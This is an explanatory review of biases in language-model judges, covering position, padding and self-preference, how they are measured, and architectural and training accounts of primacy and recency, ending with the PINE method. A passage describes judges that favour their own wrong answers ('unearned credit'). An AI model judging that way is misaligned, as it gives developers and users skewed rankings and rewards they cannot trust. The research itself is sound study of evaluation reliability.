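# Why language-model judges are biased: explanations from architecture, training and familiarity

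## What a judge bias is and what would count as explaining it

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that compares or scores answers, usually ones written by other language models. Developers use such judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because a request like "write a travel blog post about Hawaii" has no answer key. They use the verdicts to rank models on leaderboards, filter training data and provide rewards in training, so a systematic error in the verdicts can spread into the next models. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, an early systematic test of LLM judges, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, and collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human vote 85% of the time, while humans agreed with one another 81% of the time.

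Judges work in three formats. In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question and two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single scoring, it reads one answer and returns a number, say from 1 to 10. In a yes/no rubric, it checks an answer against separate criteria (such as "no commas") and returns a yes or no for each. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) studied the yes/no rubric format.

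Much of the evidence on bias comes from pairwise comparison, where the order of the answers is an obvious thing to vary. But rubric prompts also list score options and criteria in some order, and *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that this order affects scores too. Even its least biased judge, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked a different answer first in 21 to 38% of cases when the order was balanced instead of fixed. The format also affects how often a judge can separate two answers. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three judges score the same 15,406 answers. The top score was tied for 77 to 78% of prompts with a yes/no verdict, compared with 40 to 47% on a scale from 0 to 100. A small bias could therefore decide the winner in one format but have no visible effect in another because the answers tie.

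### When a preference is a bias

A language-model judge is biased when a feature that should not count towards quality systematically affects its verdicts. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests for this by giving a judge an instruction, a question and two answers. The test then changes one thing that should make no difference, such as adding an invented citation to the worse answer, and runs the judge again. The paper counts a changed verdict as bias.

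Many judges change a few verdicts when they receive exactly the same prompt twice, so changes after an edit suggest a systematic bias only if they outnumber the changes on repetition. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, therefore sent each original prompt a second time and subtracted the rate of changes on repetition from the rate after the edit. A judge that changes 26 verdicts in 100 after the edit and 10 in 100 on repetition has an excess of 16 in 100.

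"Should not count" is the harder part, since no measurement supplies it. Someone has to decide what quality is.

When a judge compares two identical answers, no standard of quality can separate them, so any verdict other than a tie reflects position. Gondara and colleagues ran 4,000 such comparisons per judge. DeepSeek-V4-Flash returned a tie in 95.8% of them and Qwen3.5-9B in 99.6%. Nemotron-3-Nano did so in only 42.3%, and it chose the first answer far more often than the second.

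A judge can pass this test and still have position bias. Gondara and colleagues also ran 500 comparisons per judge in both orders, scoring each verdict from +2 (strongly for the first slot) to −2 (strongly for the second). Let q be the judge's average preference for one answer over the other, and b its average preference for the first slot. Swapping the answers changes the sign of q but not of b, so the average verdicts in the two orders are q + b and −q + b, and half their sum is b. DeepSeek and Qwen, which had handled identical answers almost perfectly, both had a b of −0.33, a lean towards the second slot. Nemotron's was +0.89. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) similarly found that the judges it checked tied every pair of identical plain answers, and that order began to matter only once one answer had citation-like formatting. So position bias can't be a constant bonus for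 one slot. Exact duplicates are plausibly easy to detect, which would make the identical-answer test too easy.

Padding is a less clear case. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding information, and put the rephrased list in front of the original, so that five points became ten. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 rated the padded version higher in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 in 8.7%. Calling this a bias assumes that repetition adds nothing, which most people would accept. Outside such constructed cases, longer answers tend to contain more. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024), human raters preferred GPT-4's detailed answers to a standard set of baseline answers 61.6% of the time, and its concise answers only 10.8% of the time. A judge with the same preference may be responding to what the longer answers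 contain, and a judge that marks an answer down for padding may be evaluating it correctly.

A judge that prefers its own answer may be biased, or its answer may be better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, separated these possibilities by using tasks with checkable answers. On one set of maths problems, among pairs with exactly one correct answer, the largest Qwen2.5 model was right about 97% of the time when it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time. The raw rate at which a judge chooses its own answers combines what *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) calls "recognized merit" and "unearned credit", and only unearned credit is a bias.

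### From prompt to verdict

The proposed explanations of judge bias refer to parts of the model and stages of its training, so readers need a short account of both.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. Attention is the step at which tokens influence one another. For each token, the layer computes a weight for every token it may draw on, then adds a mixture of their contents, in proportion to the weights, to the token's vector. The weight of token j for token i is proportional to exp(q_i · k_j / √d), where q_i (the "query") and k_j (the "key") are vectors that the layer computes from tokens i and j, and d is the number of entries in each. The weights for token i sum to 1.

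In most current chat models, a causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and the tokens before it. The model therefore processes the two answers in a pairwise prompt differently, regardless of its training. It processes the first answer without access to the second, but can use the first when processing the second. The final token of the prompt, from which the model starts writing its reply, can draw on both.

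Attention also needs a position encoding, a signal of where each token is in the sequence. The usual one, RoPE, rotates each query and key by angles that grow with the token's position, so their dot product depends on the distance between the two tokens as well as their content. A residual connection around each attention step adds the step's output to its input (x becomes x + f(x)) instead of replacing the input, so a token's earlier content passes to later layers along with whatever attention adds.

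During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Instruction tuning then trains it on examples of requests and good replies. Next, developers collect pairs of answers in which a rater has marked the better one, and use this preference data to train a reward model, which Lukassen and colleagues describe as typically an LLM that outputs a single score instead of text. In the standard set-up, if the reward model gives two answers the scores r1 and r2, the predicted probability that the rater prefers the first is 1 / (1 + exp(r2 − r1)), and training moves these predictions towards the raters' actual choices. Finally, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes the chat model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Many LLM judges are ordinary chat models trained in some version of this way.

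Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a given model. The model assigns each token a probability p_i given the tokens before it. For a text of N tokens, perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability, exp(−(1/N) Σ log p_i). A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The same text can have low perplexity for one judge and high perplexity for another.

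### How large the biases are

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues measured position bias by having GPT-3.5 answer each opening MT-Bench question twice and showing judges the two similar answers in both orders. Claude-v1 gave the same verdict both times in only 23.8% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and GPT-4 in 65.0%. Claude-v1 favoured the first answer in 75.0% of cases, but in only 11.2% when the prompt used different names for the assistants, so much of its apparent position bias was tied to the label "Assistant A".

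Zheng and colleagues used the padded lists to test for verbosity bias, the preference for longer answers. To test for what they called self-enhancement bias, they compared win rates under LLM judges with win rates under human raters. GPT-4 favoured itself by 10% and Claude-v1 favoured itself by 25%, while GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. They concluded that their data could not settle whether the models have this bias. They discussed the origin of position bias in one sentence, guessing that it comes from training data or the left-to-right architecture.

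Those models are now generations old. The broadest source on judges in use in early 2026 is *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), an audit of 21 judges from nine providers, run in March and April 2026 with about 541,000 judgments. It used three benchmarks: 2,391 MT-Bench comparisons with expert votes, 350 JudgeBench items with objectively correct answers, and 2,981 RewardBench pairs. Norman and colleagues set the temperature (which controls the randomness of the output) to 0, used a single prompt template, and suppressed the reasoning that some models produce by default before answering.

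The bias measurements come from MT-Bench, with every pair of answers shown in both orders. Position bias is |P(A wins) − 0.5|, where A is the answer shown first. It is 0 for a judge with no net preference for either position and 0.5 for a judge that always picks the first answer. Length bias is the Pearson correlation between the difference in the answers' lengths and the verdict. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which swapping the answers changes the verdict, and it comes from a separate set of runs covering 17 of the judges.

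| Judge | Position bias | Length correlation | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.002 | 0.0025 | not measured |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 0.0032 | 0.038 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.004 | 0.0044 | 0.095 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.008 | 0.0035 | 0.074 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.013 | 0.0046 | 0.137 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.015 | 0.0034 | 0.041 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.020 | 0.0004 | 0.181 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 0.037 | 0.0024 | 0.052 |
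| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 0.0007 | 0.035 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.041 | 0.0067 | 0.123 |
| GPT-4o | 0.045 | 0.0031 | not measured |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.047 | 0.0103 | 0.127 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.050 | 0.0045 | not measured |
| GLM-5 | 0.052 | 0.0024 | 0.096 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.053 | 0.0026 | 0.078 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.057 | 0.0011 | 0.077 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.058 | 0.0084 | not measured |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 0.0018 | 0.114 |
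| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.094 | 0.0030 | 0.088 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 0.0009 | 0.122 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 0.0011 | 0.189 |

Position bias ranges from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. It also varies widely within model families, with Gemini 2.5 Flash showing about sixty times the bias of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Qwen 3 8B is also the most repeatable judge in the audit, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992, so its bias is stable and has little to do with noise.

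A judge with a low net lean (first column) can still be very sensitive to order. Minimax M2.7 has a net lean of 0.020 but changes its verdict on 18% of pairs when the order is swapped. Opposite leans on different items cancel out in the net figure, and some of the flips are presumably just inconsistency. The mean flip rate also rose with difficulty, from 0.099 on MT-Bench to 0.173 on JudgeBench. It more than tripled for Llama 3.3 70B but fell for Claude Opus 4.6.

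The length correlations are all below 0.011, but Norman and colleagues caution against concluding that verbosity bias has disappeared, because they used only one template and one measure. A correlation near zero can also arise when a judge rewards extra content and punishes padding.

Experiments with edited answers suggest that something like this may be happening in newer judges. Lukassen and colleagues tested five LLM judges current in October 2026: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. Padding the worse answer changed at most 3 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, while padding the better answer changed 10 to 19, with the shift going against the padded answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo still favored padded answers in the same tests. Swapping the order of the answers changed 1 to 6 verdicts in 100 for the five newer judges, compared with 21 for GPT-4o and 37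 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The biases that need explaining have changed since 2023. Position bias is small in many strong judges but persists in some cheaper ones, and the response to padding has reversed. These changes count against any theory that predicts a fixed preference for early or long text in every judge.

### Causes and the evidence for them

"Why is this judge biased?" can be a question about what the architecture makes possible, what training instilled, or what the model computes when it judges. These explanations are compatible, so evidence for one is not evidence against the others. Suppose a judge favours the first of two answers. The causal mask may have made this bias possible by treating the two answers unequally. Training may then have strengthened the bias, left it unchanged or nearly cancelled it. In any particular verdict, some pattern of attention or some direction in the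 model's internal activations carries the bias to the output.

Architecture alone is a poor explanation for the size of a bias. Nearly all chat models use causal masks, yet position bias in the audit varied almost a hundredfold.

Lukassen and colleagues make a comparison that comes closer to isolating what happens after pretraining. They tested typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted option instead of writing text. Two of these, Perplexity Decider and Clef, are built on Qwen3.8-27B. When the prompt claimed that a majority preferred the worse answer, Qwen3.8-27B changed 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, while the derived models changed 26 and 27. The conversion added a bias, which could have come from the fine-tuning, the form of the request, the missing written explanation or the way of reading out the verdict. They state that they cannot separate these causes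 with their design.

Evidence about causes comes in grades. Roughly, from weakest to strongest on the question of where a bias comes from:

1. Correlation. Judges' verdicts go together with some feature, such as length. Content, effort or the strength of the model that wrote the answer could be responsible for both.

2. Correlation after adjustment. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) fits a logistic regression to a judge's verdicts with terms for the model, the length difference and the instruction, then sets the length term to zero to estimate the win rate at equal length. This works only as well as the regression does. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that if a model's answers are always longer than the baseline's, there are no data from which to learn how it would fare at equal length.

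3. Changed inputs. Swapping or padding the answers can show that a feature affects the verdict, provided that the edit changes nothing else, and that is hard to guarantee. *RATE* (2024), a method for testing reward models, deals with the fact that a rewrite may also fix typos. It rewrites the answer to change the feature, rewrites the result back, and compares the two rewrites with each other. By this measure, much of the apparent length bias of reward models may come from naive evaluation. Even a perfect edit leaves the mechanism open: flips, as Lukassen and colleagues put it, describe how output changes with input, "not why".

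4. Changed internals. Researchers can add a chosen direction to the activations (steering), or alter the attention mask so that neither answer comes first. If the bias shrinks, the altered part can influence it. That still isn't proof of origin. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) compared where a tracing method located a fact inside a model with where editing that fact worked best. Beyond the choice of layer, the tracing results explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in editing success.

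5. Changed training. Two models that differ only in, say, their preference labels allow a direct test of whether those labels instil the bias. Such experiments are expensive, and the result holds in the first instance for the training recipe that the researchers used.

This grading of the evidence is approximate. A careful swap experiment is better evidence than a careless steering experiment, and a result from changing a model's training may show nothing about the computation that produces a given verdict.

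Successful remedies are hard to place on this scale because they look like causal evidence but often aren't. The standard remedy for position bias, which Zheng and colleagues already used, is to run the judge in both orders and declare a winner only if the same answer wins twice. When a judge returns probabilities, Lukassen and colleagues average them over the two orders, which removes the position bias by construction, since each answer appears once in each position. In the notation from the swap test, half the difference between q + b and −q + b is q, whatever produced b. The bias might come from the causal mask, from raters who tended to click on the first answer, or from a preference for the name "Assistant A". The remedy works equally well in every case, so its success can't show which explanation is correct.

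## How attention gives early and late text more influence

Showing a judge both orders cancels position bias but does not reveal its cause. One possible cause is the architecture. The order of two answers can affect a language model's computation only through the causal mask and the position encoding, because the other components treat a token the same way wherever it appears. *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (2024) uses this fact to develop an inference method that is unaffected by the order of the answers.

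Most theories in this area try to explain the "lost in the middle" effect, and none were developed with judges in mind. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) recounts how Liu and colleagues (2023) established the effect by giving models a question along with several documents and varying the position of the relevant one. Models such as GPT-3.5 and Claude did well when that document was near the beginning or end of the prompt and much worse when it was in the middle. Accuracy plotted against position forms a U, which combines primacy (an advantage for the earliest text) with recency (an advantage for the latest).

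### Three tokens and two layers

The basic argument can be shown with three tokens and two layers, assuming that attention is uniform, so each token gives equal weight to every token it is allowed to attend to. Attention in a trained model is selective, but the assumption roughly holds in an untrained one, where the queries and keys are random, so their dot products are close to zero and the weights are nearly equal.

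Let a, b and c be the vectors at positions 1, 2 and 3. The causal mask restricts token 1 to itself, while token 2 averages two vectors and token 3 averages all three. After one layer the vectors are:

- token 1: a
- token 2: (a + b)/2
- token 3: (a + b + c)/3

So far the last token draws equally on all three positions. The second layer averages again, but this time it averages mixtures, and a is in all three of them, b in two and c in only one:

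token 3 = 1/3 × [a + (a + b)/2 + (a + b + c)/3] = 11/18 a + 5/18 b + 2/18 c

Position 1 now supplies 61% of the last token's content and position 3 only 11%. The calculation does not depend on what the tokens mean or on any training.

Residual connections change the picture, because they preserve part of each token's old vector. Suppose that the old vector and the attention average each get a weight of one half. After one layer:

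- token 1: a
- token 2: 1/4 a + 3/4 b
- token 3: 1/6 a + 1/6 b + 4/6 c

In the second layer, token 3 becomes half its own current vector plus half the average of all three. Collecting the terms for each position gives:

- a: 1/2 × 1/6 + 1/6 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/6) = 6/72 + 17/72 = 23/72
- b: 1/2 × 1/6 + 1/6 × (3/4 + 1/6) = 6/72 + 11/72 = 17/72
- c: 1/2 × 4/6 + 1/6 × 4/6 = 24/72 + 8/72 = 32/72

The middle position now has the least influence, so even this small example produces the U-shape. Of the 32 parts in c's share, 18 come from the route that skips attention in both layers. Only the last token can reach the final position by this route.

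Two more layers of the calculation show how fragile the U is. The table gives the last token's shares for positions 1, 2 and 3 as rounded percentages.

| Layers | Attention only | Half attention, half residual |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33, 33, 33 | 17, 17, 67 |
| 2 | 61, 28, 11 | 32, 24, 44 |
| 3 | 79, 18, 4 | 45, 25, 30 |
| 4 | 89, 10, 1 | 56, 24, 20 |

The U shape disappears by the fourth layer, and with enough further layers the first token has nearly all the influence in both columns. Large models have dozens of layers, so the pattern in them depends heavily on how much weight the residual connections have.

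### The pull towards the first token

The drift towards the first token doesn't require uniform attention. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved a general version for stacks of attention layers. Write P_t(i, j) for the share of token i's mixture that traces back to position j, with t counting the layers from zero. Under a causal mask, P_t(i, 1) approaches 1 for every token i as t grows. For every position j after the first,

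P_t(i, j) ≤ C(1 − (j − 1)ε)^t

where C and ε are constants between 0 and 1, and ε is smaller than 1/N for a prompt of N tokens.

The proof works because influence passes in only one direction, from earlier tokens to later ones. Softmax, the exponential formula that turns scores into attention weights, never gives an allowed token a weight of zero, so every such weight is at least some positive ε. At each layer, a token at position j or later takes at least (j − 1)ε of its mixture from the j − 1 positions before j. The mask stops those earlier positions from drawing on position j or anything after it, so the later text cannot regain the share it loses.

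The theorem assumes that the matrices producing the queries and keys stay bounded in size from layer to layer, which keeps ε above zero. It also assumes that the products of the value matrices, which transform the content that attention mixes, stay bounded. It leaves out residual connections and feed-forward layers. Because sharply peaked attention can make ε extremely small, the theorem predicts the direction of the drift but only loosely constrains its size after 30 or 80 layers.

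The theorem is also hard to apply to judges, because the first token of a judge's prompt is normally a start marker or the beginning of the instructions, not part of the first answer. Complete convergence on that token would remove the influence of both answers. A comparison depends on the ratio of the two answers' influence, and the theorem only puts an upper limit on each, which doesn't determine the ratio.

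The theory fits attention sinks more closely. These are tokens, usually the first, that attract a large share of attention despite carrying little meaning. Wu and colleagues trained two-layer networks on data with no positional pattern and still found sinks on the first token. They then tried a prefix mask, which lets all tokens attend to the first K. The theory predicts that influence will converge on the whole prefix, and sinks formed on all K tokens. Chowdhury summarises a common rival account, in which sinks are a learned place to dump surplus attention. If that is right, a heavy weight on the first token may not mean that its content matters much.

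### Decay with distance

Position encodings can pull the other way. The simplest case is ALiBi, an encoding that subtracts m(i − j) from the attention score between tokens i and j, where m is a fixed slope. In a single layer, Wu and colleagues show, a token's attention weight then falls off roughly as e^(−mx) with its distance x. Over several layers, though, distant tokens gain from the number of routes available to them. Two tokens x positions apart have (t + x choose x) routes between them by layer t, so the total influence, up to constant factors, is

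(t + x choose x) × e^(−mx)

The number of routes rises with distance while the decay term falls, so their product peaks at a distance of about x = t/(e^m − 1) tokens, where m is the slope. With the slope of 0.8 that Wu and colleagues used in their experiments, and t = 9, the peak is about 7 tokens back. With a slope of 0.01 and t = 31, it is about 3,000 tokens back, so in any shorter prompt the first token would have the most influence. Early text gains influence relative to late text as layers are added and loses it as the slope gets steeper.

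For RoPE, the corresponding decay in one layer is roughly e^(−cx²θ²), where c is a constant, x is the distance in tokens and θ is the rotation per token. Wu and colleagues derive this by assuming that the model uses only its slowest-rotating dimensions and that queries and keys start out nearly aligned. They put θ at about 1/10,000, so at a distance of 1,000 tokens x²θ² is only 0.01 and the decay is very gentle. In their experiments too, RoPE offset the early bias less than the ALiBi-style penalty did.

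The balance between early and late text therefore depends on the model's design. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (2026) notes that most relative position encodings work by favouring recent tokens in the attention scores, but that they need not do so in principle.

### Adding the residual connections

Wu and colleagues' theorem predicts that the first token approaches total influence as the number of layers grows, but in practice later tokens still influence deep models. Two theories from 2026 attribute the discrepancy to residual connections, which the theorem leaves out.

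Chowdhury takes the uniform averaging of the three-token example and works out what happens in a long prompt with H layers. Let x be a token's position as a fraction of the prompt, so that x is near 0 at the start and equals 1 at the end. With attention alone, the influence on the last token is

(ln(1/x))^(H−1) / (H−1)!

This curve is flat for one layer, but for two or more it grows without limit towards the start of the prompt and falls to zero at the end. Residual connections, with weight α on attention and 1 − α on the previous vector, give a weighted sum of such curves for 1 to H attention steps. They also add a spike of size (1 − α)^H at the last token, from the route that skips attention in every layer.

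The formulas give very different answers depending on α. In a 24-layer model with attention alone, a passage 30% of the way through the prompt has over a trillion times the influence of one at 70%, and a judge with that ratio could not read the second answer at all. The ratio is about 37 at α = 0.5 and about 2.3 at α = 0.1. The theory therefore robustly predicts the direction of the pull, but α has to be measured to know how strong the pull is.

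Chowdhury tested the shape on a 24-layer Qwen2 model with random weights, using prompts of 2,048 tokens. The test measured gradients, which show how strongly a small change to each input token would alter the model's output at the last position. The gradients formed a lopsided U and ranked positions almost exactly as the formula did (a rank correlation of 0.99). Removing RoPE made almost no difference (a correlation of 0.99 between the two versions). Untrained GPT-2 models with 12 and 24 layers also showed a U, but they use a different kind of position encoding, so RoPE removal was tested only on Qwen2.

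The U can't come from training data, since these models had not seen any. Whether the same cause explains the U in a trained model is less clear. Chowdhury compared the untrained Qwen2 with its pretrained version, averaging over 200 sequences from a question-answering dataset. The U was still there after pretraining, and the ratio between its highest and lowest points had grown from about 100 to about 1,000. Chowdhury interprets this as a sign that training failed to overcome the architecture. But training may favour the two ends for other reasons, in which case it would have deepened the U on any architecture that allowed it to.

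Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, start from trained models instead. They describe each layer by the matrix

R = (1 − λ)I + λA

where A holds the attention step's contributions, I is the identity matrix (every token keeps its own vector), and λ is the weight of attention in that layer. Multiplying these matrices across the layers gives each position's predicted influence on the last token. They prove three results for this model, given that later tokens draw on later text on average. Each further layer under a causal mask moves influence towards earlier positions, a smaller λ moves it towards later ones, and so does a position encoding that favours recent tokens.

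They also prove that, even with infinitely many layers, every token keeps some influence over itself if the values of λ across those layers have a finite sum. If the sum is infinite, influence collapses onto the first token, even with residual connections. A constant λ above zero always gives an infinite sum, so the right-hand column of the three-token table also drifts to the first token.

They estimate λ separately for every layer from the lengths of the vectors in the residual and attention branches. They compare the predicted profiles with gradient measurements on ten pretrained models, from 3 to 176 billion parameters, and several text collections. The error is the average distance influence would have to move to turn the predicted profile into the measured one, as a fraction of the prompt's length. It averages 0.62 for attention-only theory, 0.60 with a constant λ of one half, and 0.09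 with the estimated values. In the main comparison, on prompts of 256 tokens, the error with the estimated values ranged from 0.02 for MPT-30B to 0.15 for MPT-7B.

The case for attributing this success to the architecture is fairly good for the ALiBi models, because Herasimchyk and colleagues remove all content from the attention scores and keep only the mask and the fixed slopes. They can't do the same for RoPE, where zeroing the scores would also remove the position signal, so they base those predictions on attention patterns averaged over real text. In both cases the values of λ come from trained models. Chowdhury objects that this makes the claim of an architectural cause partly circular, and it does limit what the fit can show about where the bias comes from. But there is interventional evidence for the mechanism in trained models. When Herasimchyk and colleagues rescaled the attention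 branch in six models, primacy and recency moved in the predicted direction in all 24 comparisons.

### Where recency comes from

These accounts agree that the causal mask favours early text but disagree about what favours late text. In Wu and colleagues' theory, only the position encoding produces recency. Chowdhury attributes it to residual connections and finds RoPE irrelevant, while Herasimchyk and colleagues give both a role. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LayerNorm Induces Recency Bias in Transformer Decoders*, add another possible cause, the normalisation step that rescales vectors between layers. Huan and Yuan (2026), in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, conclude that neither the mask nor the residual connections alone force a U-shape.

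Some of the disagreement arises because the claims are about different models. Chowdhury's argument against RoPE applies at random initialisation, where rotating a random query or key produces another random vector. Training makes queries and keys depend on each other, so a rotation can then systematically raise or lower their dot product. RoPE could therefore have an effect in a trained judge even if it has none at initialisation.

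The two residual theories also describe different kinds of recency. In Chowdhury's formula, only the last token of the prompt gets the recency advantage, and the tokens just before it have the least influence. Herasimchyk and colleagues point this out and contrast it with the broad U they measure in trained models. The difference matters for a judge because the last token usually belongs to the closing instructions or to a marker that opens the reply, so a spike there would not favor the second answer. Only a broad band of recency could reach that answer. Chowdhury finds such a band in the pretrained Qwen2, covering the last 10 to 15% of the prompt, and describes it as learned.

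*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) reports results that seem at first to contradict the idea of growing primacy. The researchers gave four trained models (GPT-2, GPT-Neo, Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B) ten-word windows and measured how much the vector at each position contributed to the next-word prediction at each layer. The last two positions accounted for 30 to 40% of the contribution in the early layers and nearly all of it by the final layer, while the share of the first two shrank. Scrambling the words hardly changed this pattern.

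However, this result weakens Wu and colleagues' theorem less than it appears to, because Rahimi and colleagues measure where information sits at each depth, whereas the theorem concerns where it originally came from. The model predicts from the last token's final-layer vector alone, so everything that contributes to the prediction has to end up there. That vector may still consist largely of content that attention moved from position 1 in earlier layers. Rahimi and colleagues' other criticism is more serious. Multiplying attention weights across layers, as the theorem does, doesn't measure what each token contributes to the prediction, because a heavily weighted token can have a vector that hardly affects the output.

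### What training data contributes

The architecture can make some positions easier to use, but a model also learns from training which positions are useful. Wu and colleagues separated these effects with an artificial retrieval task. Each sequence contained eight items, each followed by a label, and then a query that matched at least one of the items. The network had to return the matching item's label. It had only attention layers and a small classifier on top. The test sequences used classes of items absent from training, so the network had to find the answer in the sequence.

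In one set of experiments, Wu and colleagues trained networks on data in which the matching item was equally likely to be in any position. They then compared accuracy when the same item, carrying the right label, appeared at different positions. The networks were more accurate when the item came earlier, and this advantage grew with more layers, whichever position encoding they used. ALiBi-style decay and RoPE both reduced the advantage. Since the data favoured no position, the preference must come from the architecture and the way training works on it.

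They next skewed the data so that the match was always the first or the last item, with equal probability. A two-layer network with a causal mask and no position encoding learned to favour the first position but not the last. Networks with RoPE, or with an older encoding based on sine waves, learned to favour both ends and did worst in the middle. When the training data favoured only the beginning, only the middle or only the end, the networks with encodings learned that preference instead. In this task, then, the U-shape in accuracy appeared only when the data favoured both ends. This is compatible with the U-shape Chowdhury found in untrained networks, which is a pattern in gradients and not in accuracy, since an untrained network can't retrieve anything.

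Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, make a stronger claim for the role of training. They propose that models develop a U-shaped bias toward early and late text because pretraining mixes text that requires information from anywhere in the context with text that mostly requires the latest part. To test this, they trained GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns, using tasks from research on human memory.

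In one task, the models had to repeat the whole list in any order. They learned this almost perfectly, and showed primacy mainly in that they tended to start from the beginning of the list. A second task, repeating only the last one to seven nouns, produced recency. When the models were trained on both tasks together, the two GPT-2 models showed a U-shape in accuracy. The Llama model still recalled nearly everything, but it now tended to start from either end. A sequence-completion task, which is closer to ordinary next-token prediction, gave similar results, again with a much weaker U-shape in the Llama model.

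Training on the ends of lists understandably produces recency. Primacy is harder to explain because it appears after training to repeat the whole list, which rewards every position equally. Salvatore and colleagues therefore trained two other architectures on that task. A recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and has no stack of masked attention layers, showed strong primacy. T5, whose encoder lets every token attend to tokens on both sides, recalled all positions about equally well and was as likely to start from one as from another. They conclude that primacy requires both left-to-right processing and a task that requires recalling the entire list.

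This is good evidence that processing order matters, but it doesn't show that the causal mask is the cause, because the recurrent network and T5 differ in many ways besides the direction in which they process text. The recurrent network also shows primacy without the routes that Wu and colleagues count, so primacy must have more than one possible cause.

Mamba, a language model that replaces attention with a running memory state, supports the same conclusion. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues, 2025) tested how well versions with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters could recall one fact from a list of simple facts such as "Mike likes Sara". Accuracy was again U-shaped, higher for facts at the start and end of the list than for those in the middle. The paper traced the first fact's advantage to a small set of memory channels that decay very slowly.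 Disrupting those channels sharply reduced recall of the first fact, while disrupting the same number of random channels had little effect. So a U-shaped accuracy curve isn't enough to show that attention is the cause.

Salvatore and colleagues ran a more direct test on transformers by disrupting the layers that contained strong attention sinks. Recall of whole lists got worse, most of all for the first item, and both GPT-2 models lost their U-shape on the combined task. Recall of the last few nouns did not change significantly. The intervention is imprecise, because it disrupts entire attention layers and harms recall across the whole list. However, disrupting attention at other positions did only local damage, which suggests that the first token has some role in long-range recall beyond attracting surplus attention.

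### Influence is not approval

These experiments measured either how strongly a token affects an internal vector or output, or how accurately a model can find or repeat an item. None had a model judge which of two answers was better. The theorists also distinguish influence from retrieval accuracy. Chowdhury doesn't claim that the gradient measures retrieval accuracy, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link between the two to future work.

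Inferring a verdict from influence is harder still, because extra influence can help or hurt an answer. Suppose that a judge's preference for the first answer is w₁s₁ − w₂s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are its impressions of the two answers (positive for good, negative for bad) and w₁ and w₂ are the weights that their positions give them. If both answers make the same impression s, the preference is (w₁ − w₂)s. Extra weight on the first answer then helps it when both answers are good and hurts it when both are bad. This toy model is certainly too simple, but it shows that primacy in attention doesn't by itself imply a lean towards the first answer. A constant lean requires something more, such as a learned association between coming first and being better.

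The retrieval results don't transfer easily to judging either. Finding one relevant document among many differs from weighing two answers that both matter, often in a fairly short prompt. If the judge writes an analysis before its verdict, the verdict also draws on that analysis, which comes after both answers and may quote either.

Position bias in judges can also change while the architecture and the order of the answers stay the same. For example, Claude-v1's bias towards the first answer disappeared when Zheng and colleagues renamed the assistants, a change that counting routes through the attention layers would not predict.

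## Does attention explain which answer a judge prefers?

If the flow of information between two answers decides which one a judge prefers, altering that flow should change the verdicts in a predictable direction. *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* comes closest to testing this on judges. Its method, PINE (position-invariant inference), changes how a trained model processes the prompt, without retraining it, so that the order of the answers cannot affect the output.

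### How PINE removes the effect of order

PINE changes the attention calculation in every layer:

1. The two answers can attend to each other, whereas the ordinary mask lets only the second draw on the first. Within each answer the mask stays causal, because the model would otherwise lose track of word order.
2. When an answer's tokens act as queries, PINE gives that answer the later position. Each answer is therefore processed as if it came second.
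3. For tokens after both answers, such as the closing instructions, PINE computes how strongly the token attends to each answer when the position encoding is left out. The answer with the higher average score gets the nearer position.

Averaging the scores in the third step matters because, in pilot experiments that summed them instead, longer answers scored higher and the position bias turned into a length bias.

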